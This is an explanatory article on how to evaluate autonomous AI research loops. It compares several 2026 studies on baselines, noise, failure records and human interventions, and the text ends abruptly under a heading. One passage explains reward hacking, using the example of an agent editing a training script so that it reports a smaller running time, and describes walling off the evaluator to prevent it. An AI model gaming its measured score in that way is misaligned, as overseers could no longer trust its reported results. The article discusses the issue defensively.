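# Evaluating autonomous AI research loops: what to measure besides the final score

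## How an autonomous research loop works, and what makes it autonomous

An autonomous research loop is a cycle in which an AI system proposes a change, writes the code for it, runs the experiment, reads the result and uses it to choose what to try next. The system is usually an agent, which is a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands. Many of these loops do machine learning research, because a small training run produces a score within minutes and nobody has to judge the result.

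Reports on such loops usually lead with the best score reached. A reader who knows only that score cannot tell which ideas the agent tried, how many failed, which change produced the gain, whether the gain would hold on new data, or how much of the work was done by people.

### One trial in autoresearch

The best-known small example is *autoresearch*, a code repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent works overnight on one graphics processor (GPU), trying to improve the training of a small language model. The repository has three main files. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the code that measures results, and the agent does not change it. `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and the training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The human edits `program.md`, which contains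 instructions in plain language.

One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The agent reads the training script and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a deeper model would learn more in the same time.
2. It edits `train.py` to match.
3. The script trains a model for exactly five minutes.
4. The measuring code scores the model on validation text, which the model did not see in training.
5. If the score beats the best one so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version of the file.
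6. The agent starts again from whichever version survived.

Each pass through the loop is a trial, meaning one submitted experiment with its hypothesis, code change, measured outcome and status. The trajectory is the full ordered series of trials in a run, including failures. The starting recipe is the script the search begins from, and gains are measured against it.

The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, short chunks of characters, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of B bytes,

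bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token in the text. A confident correct prediction adds little to the sum and a surprise adds a lot, so lower is better. An uncompressed byte takes eight bits, which means that a model scoring 1.0 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes and not by tokens keeps the score comparable when someone changes the set of tokens.

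Because each trial gets a fixed five minutes, the loop can run about twelve an hour, or a hundred in a night. The equal time also allows a fair comparison between changes as different as a bigger model and a new optimizer. However, Karpathy notes that scores from different machines are not comparable, and the published starting scores differ widely. In an overnight run that VentureBeat described, the agent began at 0.9979. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran the default settings on a data-centre GPU and measured about 0.991. Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, used a consumer card and got between 1.094 and 1.114. A final score of 0.98 would be a modest improvement on the first two starting scores but a very large one on the third.

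The rule in step 5 compares the score of a new valid trial, s, with the best valid score so far, b. If s is below b, the trial is a keep and b becomes s. Otherwise, the trial is a discard and b stays the same. A chart of b can therefore only fall or stay level, however good or bad the ideas are, and chance alone can lower it. Qu and Lu's unmodified script varied by 0.02 between repeats, which they attribute to randomness in training, while their plain loop improved the score by 0.009 on average over thirty trials.

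The same rule limits how an agent can search. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) point out that keep-or-revert amounts to greedy hill climbing. The agent accepts a step only if it helps immediately, so it cannot combine two changes that help only when made together, or branch off from an older version.

The kind of change an agent makes matters as much as how often it succeeds. Some proposals only alter a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Ferreira and colleagues used a program to extract 14 hyperparameters from `train.py` by collecting every variable with an all-caps name and a fixed value. They include the number of layers, which starts at 8, and the number of tokens per update, which starts at 524,288. Other proposals rewrite the program,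 for example by replacing the attention mechanism or adding a second training objective. This difference is called the proposal type, and it can't be determined from the best score.

Every trial also uses an evaluator, the program that scores the trial and checks whether it followed the rules. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, prompts, budgets and stopping rules. Autoresearch has hardly any harness. The user opens an off-the-shelf coding agent in the folder, switches off its permission checks and asks it to begin. Autoresearch's evaluator is in `prepare.py`, which Karpathy marks "do not modify".

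In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) built a system whose agents can search the web and check a file's syntax and size before submitting it. The agents can write only inside their own folders, and the scoring happens outside the code they edit. This separation guards against reward hacking, which is raising the measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. For example, if a training script reported its own running time, an agent could edit it to print a smaller number.

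Besides keeps and discards, Ning and colleagues' harness distinguishes seven other outcomes, including crashes before and during training, files over the size limit, overruns of the training or evaluation budget, and runs that were fast but missed a required accuracy. These trials are ineligible and yield no countable score, but the next agent still reads their labels in the lineage, the record of earlier trials and their outcomes. In autoresearch, the most durable part of the record is a branch of saved code versions to which the agent adds each improvement, according to Karpathy's announcement as reposted by Garry's List. The Carnegie Mellon lineage also includes hypotheses, running times and crash summaries, so later agents can see which approaches failed.

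Fortune (2026) reported the result that made autoresearch famous. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about one per 35 experiments. Training time fell by 11% when Karpathy applied those 20 changes to a larger model. Trying the changes on a larger model comes close to a held-out test, which relies on data or a measurement that the agent never sees during the search and that the experimenter uses only once, at the end. The validation score cannot serve as a held-out test because the agent reads it after every trial, and hundreds of choices based on one text can end up fitting that text's quirks. Autoresearch, whose design is "One GPU, one file, one metric," includes no held-out test.

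### Ancestry, and two meanings of "end to end"

Hyperparameter search is the earliest predecessor of these loops. Random search, Bayesian optimization and evolution strategies try combinations of predefined settings and differ in how they pick the next combination. Program search looks for better code instead. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model writes programs and an evaluator decides which ones to keep. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to larger algorithms and to computing infrastructure. Ning and colleagues place their own loop in this line of work and apply it to entire training pipelines, where crashes and size limits become part of the feedback. The AI Scientist (2024) took a different direction by also generating research ideas and writing the paper.

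That addition gave "end to end" a second meaning. A loop like autoresearch runs end to end when no one intervenes between the proposal and the score, and its scoring metric is fixed from the start. A question-to-paper system must also produce the research question. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) built one, described in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, that goes through literature review, hypothesis, planning, experiment, analysis and writing. Other agents score the work at checkpoints, and a low score sends the project back to an earlier stage.

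The two kinds of system treat a wrong idea differently. Chen and colleagues' system produced a paper on predicting sea temperatures, which tested the hypothesis that a new forecasting method would beat three simple ones. The hypothesis failed at all four time horizons, and the paper reports the failure as a finding. In autoresearch, a method that failed this way would be discarded. A fair measure of the first kind of system has to give credit for a sound negative result, which a best-so-far score cannot do. An agent's skill at lowering such a score is also weak evidence of whether it could choose a question worth asking.

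### Autonomy as something to record

"Autonomous" in a paper's title usually means that nobody picked the individual trials. People still made decisions before, between and after the trials, and it is easy to record who chose the problem, built the harness, wrote the prompts, repaired failures, changed direction and stopped the run. Three studies from 2026 disclose enough of this to compare. Ning and colleagues report 1,197 trials in three main searches. Safdar and Saadeldin let a single agent redesign an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. Chen and colleagues' system spent just under fourteen hours on its paper about spatial regression, which estimates values on a map from other values on the same map.

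People set the problem every time, but they gave the agents different amounts of freedom. The Carnegie Mellon agents received public training tasks with the metric, starting recipe and editable files already fixed. Safdar and Saadeldin wrote a brief with a scientific question, design constraints and a computing budget. Chen and colleagues asked for a four-page paper presenting a new machine-learning algorithm for climate research. The algorithm had to run on an ordinary computer, but the agent had to find the topic itself.

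Ning and colleagues fixed their harness, prompts, background documents and division into roles before launch, and changed none of them during a reported run. A role is the part of the problem assigned to one agent, such as architecture or optimizer. They developed this setup through prompt development and preliminary runs that they leave out of the totals, and the prompts draw on past experience. For example, the architecture agent reads in its prompt that past wins in its field came from structural changes, and that an idea to change one number probably belongs in another field. When that agent then proposes structural changes, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

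A model can take over part of this work. In Qu and Lu's system, a second loop reads the first loop's code and rewrites how it searches. Qu and Lu still decide how often the second loop does this and which four steps it follows.

In the Carnegie Mellon searches, nobody repaired failed trials; the harness passed the error message to the next agent. People could still pause the searches, and Ning and colleagues exclude these "human pauses" from their figures for trials per hour. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could fix bugs in its own code, but it kept checking the queue after submitting a job, so the researchers had to amend the brief to make it end its turn. In the spatial-regression project, reviewing agents caught two programming errors, one of which had made the confidence intervals meaningless. A person intervened on a smaller matter, telling the writing agent that references did not count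 towards the page limit.

The largest differences concern who changed the direction of the research. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, from the first brief to the decision to stop. Between those two, they gave the agent access to the research literature, allowed changes to code, twice moved the work to harder image collections, and told the agent to favour structural ideas when progress stalled. They describe all nine as strategic and leave tactical choices, such as which hypothesis to test next, to the agent. One of the nine is hard to call purely strategic. Before the last phase, they added five example directions to the brief, and the agent's proposals in that phase included versions of all five. At least two had been in the brief earlier, and the agent had never taken them up by itself. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the list shaped the direction, and it is hard to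 see the agent's choices in that phase as independent of it.

Chen and colleagues count four steering events, one of which determined the paper's topic. The system's first pass produced a complete study on synthetic data. A person then sent it back to the hypothesis stage to look for something with more empirical weight, and allowed it to install a software package for reading real climate records, which it had avoided doing on the first pass. The published result comes from the second pass. A report that called the work autonomous without mentioning this directive would credit the agent with a human's judgement that the first study was not good enough.

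Stopping deserves its own entry because a person who can extend a run until the score improves will get a better score than a fixed deadline would give. The Carnegie Mellon harness stops automatically, by default after 48 hours or after four hours without a keep. Safdar and Saadeldin stopped their run by hand when the last phase stopped improving after 18 hypotheses. In the third case, review scores determined when each stage ended, but a person then read the draft and asked for missing related work and figures.

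The totals of zero, nine and four can't be used to rank the three studies, because each counts interventions differently. Ning and colleagues start counting at launch. Chen and colleagues leave out a later round of formatting that a person ran with a different model, and a check of the paper's claims that a person ordered. Even Safdar and Saadeldin, the most candid of the three teams, leave an episode out of their table of nine. They mention elsewhere that they dropped the template for log entries to save tokens and saw the agent's decisions get worse. A dated entry for each intervention would be more useful than any total, provided it gives the text that changed and the proposals that came next. A reader could then check whether the agent changed course on its own or because someone had just told it to.

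### Two invented logs with the same final score

Suppose two agents each run twenty trials on the same machine. Both start with a recipe that scores 0.9950 bits per byte and finish at 0.9820. The logs are made up, but the settings in log A and their starting values come from autoresearch.

| Trial | Log A: change | Outcome | Log B: change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matrix learning rate 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.9931, keep | New activation function | 0.9957, discard |
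| 2 | Matrix learning rate → 0.07 | 0.9958, discard | Predict two tokens at once | out of memory |
| 3 | Weight decay 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.9938, discard | Same, with a smaller layer | 0.9981, discard |
| 4 | Halve text per update | 0.9889, keep | Share parts of attention between heads | crash |
| 5 | Halve it again | 0.9902, discard | Same, with the bug fixed | 0.9946, keep |
| 6 | Warm-down 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.9881, keep | New optimizer for embeddings | 0.9990, discard |
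| 7 | Warm-down → 0.7 | 0.9876, keep | Reuse one block in a cycle | crash |
| 8 | Warm-down → 0.8 | 0.9883, discard | Same, with the bug fixed | over time limit |
| 9 | Embedding learning rate 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.9869, keep | Link early and late layers | 0.9951, discard |
| 10 | Embedding learning rate → 1.0 | 0.9874, discard | Add a table of word pairs | out of memory |
| 11 | Layers 8 → 9 | 0.9842, keep | Time each layer | 0.9947, discard |
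| 12 | Layers → 10 | 0.9861, discard | Faster attention code | 0.9839, keep |
| 13 | Scalar learning rate 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.9847, discard | Double text per update | 0.9862, discard |
| 14 | Final learning rate 0 → 0.05 | 0.9834, keep | Full attention in every layer | 0.9820, keep |
| 15 | Final learning rate → 0.1 | 0.9836, discard | Gate on attention output | 0.9826, discard |
| 16 | Weight decay 0.2 → 0.15 | 0.9829, keep | One gate per head | crash |
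| 17 | Weight decay → 0.12 | 0.9833, discard | Same, with the bug fixed | 0.9823, discard |
| 18 | Warm-up 0 → 0.02 | 0.9840, discard | Share input and output weights | 0.9874, discard |
| 19 | Output learning rate 0.004 → 0.005 | 0.9820, keep | Extra training objective | crash |
| 20 | Output learning rate → 0.006 | 0.9825, discard | Same, with the bug fixed | 0.9831, discard |

Between trials 10 and 11 of log B, a person left the agent a note: find out where the five minutes go.

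Log A contains only hyperparameter changes. Every trial returned a valid score, and the loop kept nine. Six of the nine improved the score by less than 0.001. If two runs of the same script can differ by that much, chance could explain any of the six. Together, those six make up about a third of the total gain. An ordinary hyperparameter search over the same settings might have done as well.

Log B has seven ineligible trials and three keeps, so it looks worse at first. The agent submitted a repaired version after five of the seven failures, and one of those became a keep. Trial 12, which introduced faster attention code, accounts for 0.0107 of the total gain of 0.0130. The faster code lets the model train on more text in five minutes, but the model doesn't learn more from the same amount of text, so the gain might disappear on a machine where the old code was already fast. The agent also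 made this change two trials after the note, and until then it had gained 0.0004 on its own.

Someone who wants to run an agent unattended overnight has some reason to prefer the first agent. Trial 12 is the better pick for someone looking for a change to carry over to another project, who would also want to know who wrote the note. Neither log includes a held-out test, so the tie holds only for the validation text, and both agents saw their scores on that text throughout.

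## Trial records from a system of specialist agents

Ning and colleagues recorded every trial in their three main searches, including the failures, so a reader can examine more than the final scores. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### Three tasks and their limits

The largest search took place on Parameter Golf, a 2026 OpenAI contest to train a language model to predict web text. The weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over 1,000 people submitted more than 2,000 entries, and the great majority mentioned using coding agents. Ning and colleagues started from one of the record entries, so people and agents had already worked hard on their starting recipe.

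The second task trains a 12-layer model with nanochat, Karpathy's code for building a small chatbot from scratch. Each trial can train for up to 90 minutes on eight H100s. The score, CORE, combines the model's results on 22 tests of language and knowledge.

In the third task, a network learns to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the score is the training time in seconds. A training recipe counts only if the network's accuracy, averaged over ten runs, reaches 96%.

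| | Parameter Golf | NanoChat-D12 | CIFAR-10 Airbench96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Bits per byte (lower is better) | CORE (higher is better) | Training seconds (lower is better) |
| Main limits | 16,000,000 bytes, 10 minutes of training, 10 minutes of evaluation | 90 minutes of training | Mean accuracy of at least 96% |
| Roles | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Trials | 900 | 200 | 97 |
| Keeps | 36 | 5 | 4 |
| Starting score | 1.0810 | 0.1618 | 26.356 |
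| Final score | 1.0722 | 0.2244 | 25.146 |
| Reported gain | 0.81% | 38.7% | 4.59% |
| Source of the starting score | Public leaderboard | One local run | Ten local runs |

The searches differed in compute as well as in scores. Going by the time limits, the first two searches could each have used up to 2,400 GPU-hours, while the CIFAR-10 search needed fewer than ten.

### What the harness recorded

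To submit a trial, an agent has to state its hypothesis in one sentence, name the earlier trial it builds on and predict how much the score will change. The harness runs the experiment and records the trial's status, the measured score, the difference from the best score so far, the time taken, the file size and any notes.

The prediction could be very useful, because an agent that often predicts the size of a change correctly probably understands the problem better than one that reaches the same score through many wrong guesses. However, Ning and colleagues do not list the prediction among the columns of their public table, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

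The harness gives every trial one of nine statuses:

| Status | When the harness assigns it |
|---|---|
| Keep | The trial is valid and beats the best score so far |
| Discard | The trial is valid and does not beat it |
| Crash | Training fails without a valid score, or the finished model cannot be packed into a file |
| Preflight crash | The code has a syntax error, or the job never reaches a GPU |
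| Size blocked | The file exceeds 16,000,000 bytes, before or after training |
| Training overrun | Training exceeds its time limit by more than five seconds |
| Evaluation overrun | Evaluation exceeds 600 seconds, with no tolerance |
| Disqualified | Mean accuracy falls below 96% (CIFAR-10 only) |
| Harness abort | The harness or the job scheduler fails |

These labels separate failures that differ widely in their causes and in how much compute they use. A preflight crash uses no GPU time, while an evaluation overrun in Parameter Golf can occupy eight GPUs for about twenty minutes. A harness abort is not the agent's fault, and the harness leaves it out of the list of recent trials that agents read. An ineligible trial can still have a good measurement, for example when a model trains well but is slightly too large.

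### Keeps, discards and ineligible trials

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 were keeps (3.8%) and 592 were valid but did not improve the best score (49.5%). The other 560 (46.8%) gave no countable score.

The failure rate of almost half depends heavily on the task. In the CIFAR-10 search, 81 of the 97 trials missed the accuracy requirement. Jordan's *cifar10 airbench* reports that the published recipe averages exactly 96.00%, so the agents started right at the limit, and almost any shortcut that reduced accuracy disqualified the trial.

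Parameter Golf must account for most of the remaining 479 ineligible trials, because the NanoChat search had only 200 trials. The size limit was the main obstacle in Parameter Golf, especially for the agents working on architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits). NanoChat agents mostly submitted changes that ran properly but did not help. The same agents would therefore look careless or careful depending on how close the starting recipe was to a limit.

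The keeps are just as hard to add up, because their gains vary so much in size. Trial 20 of the NanoChat search raised CORE by 0.0334, more than half of that search's total gain. In Parameter Golf, trial 746 lowered the score by 0.000005 and trial 750 by another 0.000036. Ning and colleagues' harness warns an agent that its ideas may be running out when its last five trials all moved the score by less than 0.0005. Both Parameter Golf keeps are far below that threshold, yet each counts as one of the 45. Listing each keep with the size of its gain would avoid this problem.

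### What each percentage means

The 0.81% for Parameter Golf is the fall in bits per byte divided by 1.0810, the public leaderboard score, which Ning and colleagues did not remeasure on their own cluster. That score is credible as a public record because OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. But training time is fixed, as in autoresearch, so the same starting code could score differently on another cluster.

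The two scores also come from different procedures. The public number is an average of three runs, whereas the final score is the lowest result among 900 trials that each trained one model, so it is probably somewhat lucky. Running the unchanged recipe once on the local cluster would have taken less than three GPU-hours, and a few repeats of both recipes would have given a much more reliable percentage.

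In a similar project, remeasuring the baseline changed the apparent gain. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed quality. The public baseline was 3,250 steps, but under the company's own verification rule it needed 3,290. GPT-5.5 reduced the count to 3,234, which saved 56 steps against the remeasured baseline but only 16 against the public one. In Parameter Golf, measuring the baseline locally could have made the gain larger or smaller.

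Even with a perfect denominator, 0.81% is hard to interpret, because no model can reach zero bits per byte. Earlier progress in the contest is a more helpful comparison. OpenAI gives the naive baseline's score as 1.22, so entrants had already lowered the score by about 0.14 when the leaderboard reached 1.0810. The agents lowered it by another 0.0088, about 6% of that earlier reduction.

### Where the NanoChat gain came from

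The 38.7% for NanoChat looks far more impressive, partly because of the scale. On nanochat's *core metric* scale, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. For a test with accuracy a and a random-guessing accuracy r, this means

centred score = (a − r) / (1 − r).

For example, 40% on a test with four choices per question becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. CORE starts near zero for weak models, so a modest absolute gain can be a large percentage increase. The agents' gain was 0.0626, or about 6% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. It closed about two thirds of the gap to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which scores 0.2565.

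The starting score came from a single run, and CORE is noisy. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists seven identical runs of a larger, 24-layer model, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. If the 12-layer model varies as much, the starting score could easily be off by 0.008, and the true gain could be anywhere from 32% to 46%. The final score is also noisy. Still, the gain of 0.0626 is almost four times the spread between those seven runs, so the model very probably did improve.

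The CORE score improved mainly because the model trained on more text. In the starting recipe, three out of every four layers look back over only half of the available context. On Ning and colleagues' machines, these layers used slow attention code. Trial 7 let all 12 layers look at the full context, which allowed a faster method, and CORE rose from 0.1618 to 0.1695. Trial 20 used the available time to train on more text and reached 0.2029. Trials 24 and 25 continued in that direction and reached 0.2241. Much later, trial 156 added a learned adjustment for each word in the vocabulary, which raised CORE by another 0.0003.

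The three kept changes that lengthened training therefore account for 0.0546 of the total, or 87%. The steps from trials 7 and 156 are both smaller than the spread between identical runs of the larger model.

In their main account, Ning and colleagues describe the ratio of training tokens to parameters as rising from 12 to 100 and then to 130. An appendix presents the same three numbers as ratios for different stages of training, so the exact schedule is unclear. A 12-layer nanochat model has about 110 million parameters of the kind used in this ratio, by jkminder's count in *d12_optimized_286m_seed1*. On the main account, the training text would have grown from about 1.3 billion tokens to 14 billion.

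Faster attention is unlikely to have freed up enough time for all of that. According to the nanochat instructions, a quick 12-layer training run on eight GPUs takes about five minutes. Even if the slow attention code tripled that time, most of the 90 minutes would have been unused from the start. At the normal speed, a run with ten times as much text would take around an hour. So a large part of the 38.7% probably comes from using time that the starting recipe left idle.

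The attention change was also not new. The nanochat documentation recommends full attention in every layer for machines without Flash Attention 3, a fast attention software package. The agent deserves credit for finding the bottleneck, since a problem like this can take a human engineer days. But the percentage does not distinguish fixing a slow installation from discovering a better way to train.

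A stronger denominator would be the starting recipe with fast attention, trained for the full 90 minutes. A rough check is also possible with jkminder's public models, which include versions trained on about 10 to 200 tokens per parameter. Measuring CORE for the versions near 10 and 130 would show roughly the effect of more text alone, though the training data may differ.

The nanochat leaderboard ranks recipes by the time they need to match GPT-2's CORE score, so time spent on additional training text counts against a recipe. In Ning and colleagues' version, additional text carries no penalty until the run reaches 90 minutes. A search using the leaderboard's metric could therefore have ended with a different recipe.

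### Where the CIFAR-10 gain came from

The CIFAR-10 percentage has the best baseline of the three. Ning and colleagues ran the unmodified recipe ten times, each time in a fresh process, and timed the agents' recipes in the same way. The unmodified recipe averaged 26.356 seconds. Jordan's published time is 27.3 seconds, and using it as the baseline would have raised the reported speedup from 4.59% to 7.9%.

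The recipe had already become much faster before any agent worked on it. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) reports reaching 96% accuracy in 46.3 seconds. The earlier speedups left less room for another large improvement, so a gain of a few percent is more respectable than it looks next to NanoChat's 38.7%.

The final recipe differs from the starting one in four ways:

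- It skips most of the validation checks that the script ran only for its log.
- It trains for 42 passes through the images instead of 45.
- It raises the peak learning rate to 11.
- It reaches that peak after 5% of training instead of 10%.

Skipping the checks shortens the measured time but does not help the network learn faster. It would not have improved the result under the timing rule in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which excludes evaluation and logging. It still saves time for someone who runs the whole script and does not need the log.

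In describing the final recipe, Ning and colleagues do not say how much of the 1.21-second gain came from each of the four changes. Dropping three of the 45 passes removes 6.7% of the training, which could account for the whole gain if time were proportional to the number of passes. The time after each kept change, excluding the checks, would show how much of the speedup came from training.

The accuracy margin is also tiny. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so ten runs produce 100,000 predictions. The final recipe, trial 70, needed 96,000 correct predictions and got 96,008. Trial 60 was almost as fast and had a longer warm-up, and it got 95,956. Ning and colleagues describe the shorter warm-up in trial 70 as a fix for that shortfall. This is plausible, but the two trials differ by only 52 predictions in 100,000. Ten new runs of each recipe would help show whether trial 70 reached the target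 because of the warm-up or by luck.

| Search | Reported gain | The same final score against another reference |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 0.81% below the public record | About 6% of the contest's earlier progress |
| NanoChat-D12 | 38.7% above one local run | About 66% of the gap to GPT-2 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 4.59% below ten local runs | 7.9% below the published time |

### How many trials changed the architecture?

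Ning and colleagues argue that their agents did more than tune numbers. Part of their evidence is that 157 trials, or 13.1% of the total, were architecture trials. This would be an important result if it reflected the agents' choices, but it may mostly reflect how the researchers divided the work.

Each search had one architecture agent, out of ten agents in Parameter Golf and five in each of the other two searches. If trials were divided equally among agents, the architecture agents would have 10%, 20% and 20% of the trials, or 149 in total. The audit found 157 architecture trials, which make up about 11%, 21% and 21%. A count based on the role or domain label would be about the same whatever the architecture agents proposed.

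The label has some meaning because the prompt favors structural changes, but the prompt also allows small adjustments, such as adding or removing one layer. An agent in another role can rewrite the program by adding a training objective or a new quantization method. The count can therefore include changes that only alter a number and miss real rewrites.

Some changes are hard to classify even after a careful reading of the code. Ning and colleagues call trial 7 of the NanoChat search an attention-path rewrite and use it as an example of a program change. In nanochat's documentation, however, the switch to full attention is a single command-line option. Whether it counts as a hyperparameter change or a rewrite depends on how the code is organised.

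The individual examples are better evidence than the total. Agents proposed clearly structural ideas: sharing parts of attention between heads, adding a table of word pairs, training the model to predict two tokens at once, and making the image network shallower. In Parameter Golf, the final recipe included three structural changes: a rescaling of layers the model reuses, separate adjustments for two kinds of attention query, and a gate on the output of each attention head. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, changes to the network usually reduced accuracy too much, and none of the architecture agent's trials were kept.

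Combining known techniques well is useful work, but a table of proposal types should also have a column for the source of each idea. The final Parameter Golf recipe trains the model a little during evaluation, using only text that the evaluator has already scored. It also uses a more detailed version of GPTQ, a method for quantizing a trained model. OpenAI highlights contest entries that had used both techniques. The agents could draw on the web and a library of contest entries, and Ning and colleagues describe the results as combinations of known techniques.

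A better audit would compare the code before and after each trial. Two people who did not know the agent's role could each judge whether the trial changed only a value or the structure of the program, and report how often they disagreed. Outsiders can't do this for most trials, because the public archive includes saved code only for kept trials and final recipes. For the rest, they would have to judge from the one-sentence hypotheses.

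### Equal shares of work, unequal results

The harness gave each role a similar number of trials, with 84 to 96 in Parameter Golf, 33 to 45 in NanoChat and 18 to 21 in CIFAR-10. Large differences in the number of keeps therefore cannot come from one role getting most of the attempts.

In Parameter Golf, all ten roles produced at least one keep. The optimizer, quantization and evaluation-time training roles had five each, and the other seven produced the remaining 21 between them. In NanoChat, the systems role, which works on speed, produced three of the five keeps, and the schedule and architecture roles had one each. The optimizer agent searched the web most often but never improved the score. In CIFAR-10, the optimizer role had two keeps, and the regularization role (which discourages overfitting) and the image augmentation role (which alters the training images) had one each.

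Five keeps are too few to show that the systems agent was the best researcher in the NanoChat group. If each keep had gone to one of the five roles at random, some role would have received three or more in about 29% of cases. The keeps were also not independent, because the later ones extended an approach that an earlier one had introduced. The size of the steps is stronger evidence that speed and training length were the best places to look for improvements in that environment.

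The parent trials make individual credit even more doubtful. In Parameter Golf, 33 keeps built on an earlier trial from the same search, and in 32 of them that earlier trial came from another role. With ten roles of equal size, picking parents at random would give about 30 out of 33, so the 32 is little evidence of unusually good teamwork. The agent with the keep often made the last change to a recipe that several others had built. Comparing roles by their keeps can't show what the search would have lost without one of them. The 600 control trials that Ning and colleagues ran with other arrangements are more informative on that point.

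### A failed trial and its repair

Trial 587 in Parameter Golf shows why the details of a failure can be worth keeping. An agent added z-loss, a penalty that stops a model's raw output scores from drifting to extreme values. The agent applied it only to the small updates the model makes during evaluation, so it took no time from the main training.

The trial scored 1.072431, but the file was 2,056 bytes (about 0.013%) over the 16,000,000-byte limit. The harness marked the trial as size blocked and recorded both the score and the number of excess bytes. Since the trial had a measured score, the problem must have appeared when the harness packed the finished model, after the GPU work was done.

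Trial 596 used the same z-loss idea and made room for it by shrinking the source code, which counts towards the size limit along with the weights. The new file was 15,995,930 bytes, 6,126 bytes smaller than the previous one. The trial scored 1.072251 and was kept. Trials 746 and 750 then refined this version into the final recipe.

The record made the repair much easier. If it had contained only the word "failed", the next agent might have dropped z-loss or changed the quantization method. Instead, the agent could see from the score that the idea was worth another attempt, and from the byte count exactly how much space it needed.

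How much z-loss itself contributed is less clear. Trial 596 used the same mechanism as trial 587 but scored 0.00018 better, so something else in the code or ordinary variation between runs also affected the result. Running trial 596 several times with and without z-loss would answer this.

One successful repair also doesn't show how often agents recover from failure. Ning and colleagues describe this case and the CIFAR-10 warm-up in detail, but the three searches had 560 ineligible trials. Their public table lists each trial's hypothesis, parent and status, so someone could count how many failures led to a valid trial of the same idea, how many attempts that took and how many of the repaired ideas improved the score.

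## Long runs and large archives observed after the fact

The Carnegie Mellon searches stopped by default after 48 hours, but two other studies from 2026 follow research loops for weeks. Safdar and Saadeldin kept one agent on one problem for ten weeks and about 100 experiments, and Li (March 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents ran in 27 days. Both studies are observational, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns in the records afterwards and did not rerun the search with a single condition changed. Such records can help researchers decide what to measure, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused the patterns.

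### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin asked their agent to improve a vision transformer that had to use attention to compare channels, the separate feature maps that a network computes from an image (one might respond to edges, another to a colour). Vision transformers normally use attention to compare positions in the image. Language models are trained on much less text about attention between channels, so the researchers expected some of the agent's assumptions to be wrong.

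The agent ran one experiment at a time and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. For each trial it logged the motivation, the exact change, the result and whether it kept the change. The experiments moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and then to ImageNet-1K, which has over a million larger photographs.

| Phase | Images | Trials in the log | Keeps | Success rate | Best accuracy, start to end |
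|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 15 | 36% | 69.67% to 95.10% |
| 1b (with access to the literature) | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 8 | 38% | 95.10% to 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 31 | 10 | 32% | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K | 17 | 2 | 12% | 77.65% to 77.91% |

The success rate barely changed over three phases, but the average gain from a kept change fell from 1.70 percentage points in phase 1 to about 0.2 in phases 1b and 2. Anyone tracking only the success rate would not have noticed a decline until ImageNet.

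Safdar and Saadeldin divide phase 1 into three regimes. In the discovery regime (trials 1 to 6), the agent kept four changes, with an average gain of 5.71 points. In the exploitation regime (trials 7 to 13), it kept five of seven changes, mostly to training settings, with an average gain of 0.32. In the saturation regime (trials 14 to 42), it kept six of 29, with an average gain of 0.17. They consider this last regime the main problem of long autonomous runs, because the agent kept producing plausible ideas and had no way of noticing that few useful ones were left.

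The log supports the general decline better than it supports the three regimes. Trial 1 gained 21.41 points, and without it the discovery average drops from 5.71 to 0.48, not far above the exploitation average. The saturation regime is uneven. The agent kept none of trials 14 to 20, six of trials 21 to 30, and none of the last twelve. Trial 21, which switched off two methods of blending training images, gained 0.68 points, a larger gain than four of the five trials kept in the exploitation regime. Safdar and Saadeldin drew the boundaries after seeing the results, and someone else could reasonably have marked a second productive stretch in the middle of the "wall".

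*Rehearse* (2026) reports diminishing returns in the logs of AutoSOTA, another automated research system. In the first two iterations, 70% of changes helped, compared with 43% from the sixth onwards. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. As in the ten-week run, the size of the gains fell much faster than their frequency, so an evaluation should plot both against trial number.

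The published log also has gaps, which readers can see because Safdar and Saadeldin published the whole table. Six hypothesis numbers have no entry, and the success rates exclude them. One phase 2 trial scored 84.11%, higher than the 83.37% at which the phase ended, but it is marked "discarded" with no reason given. Longer training may explain its score, since it added 1.70 points to the phase's final network.

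### One change and four fifths of the gain

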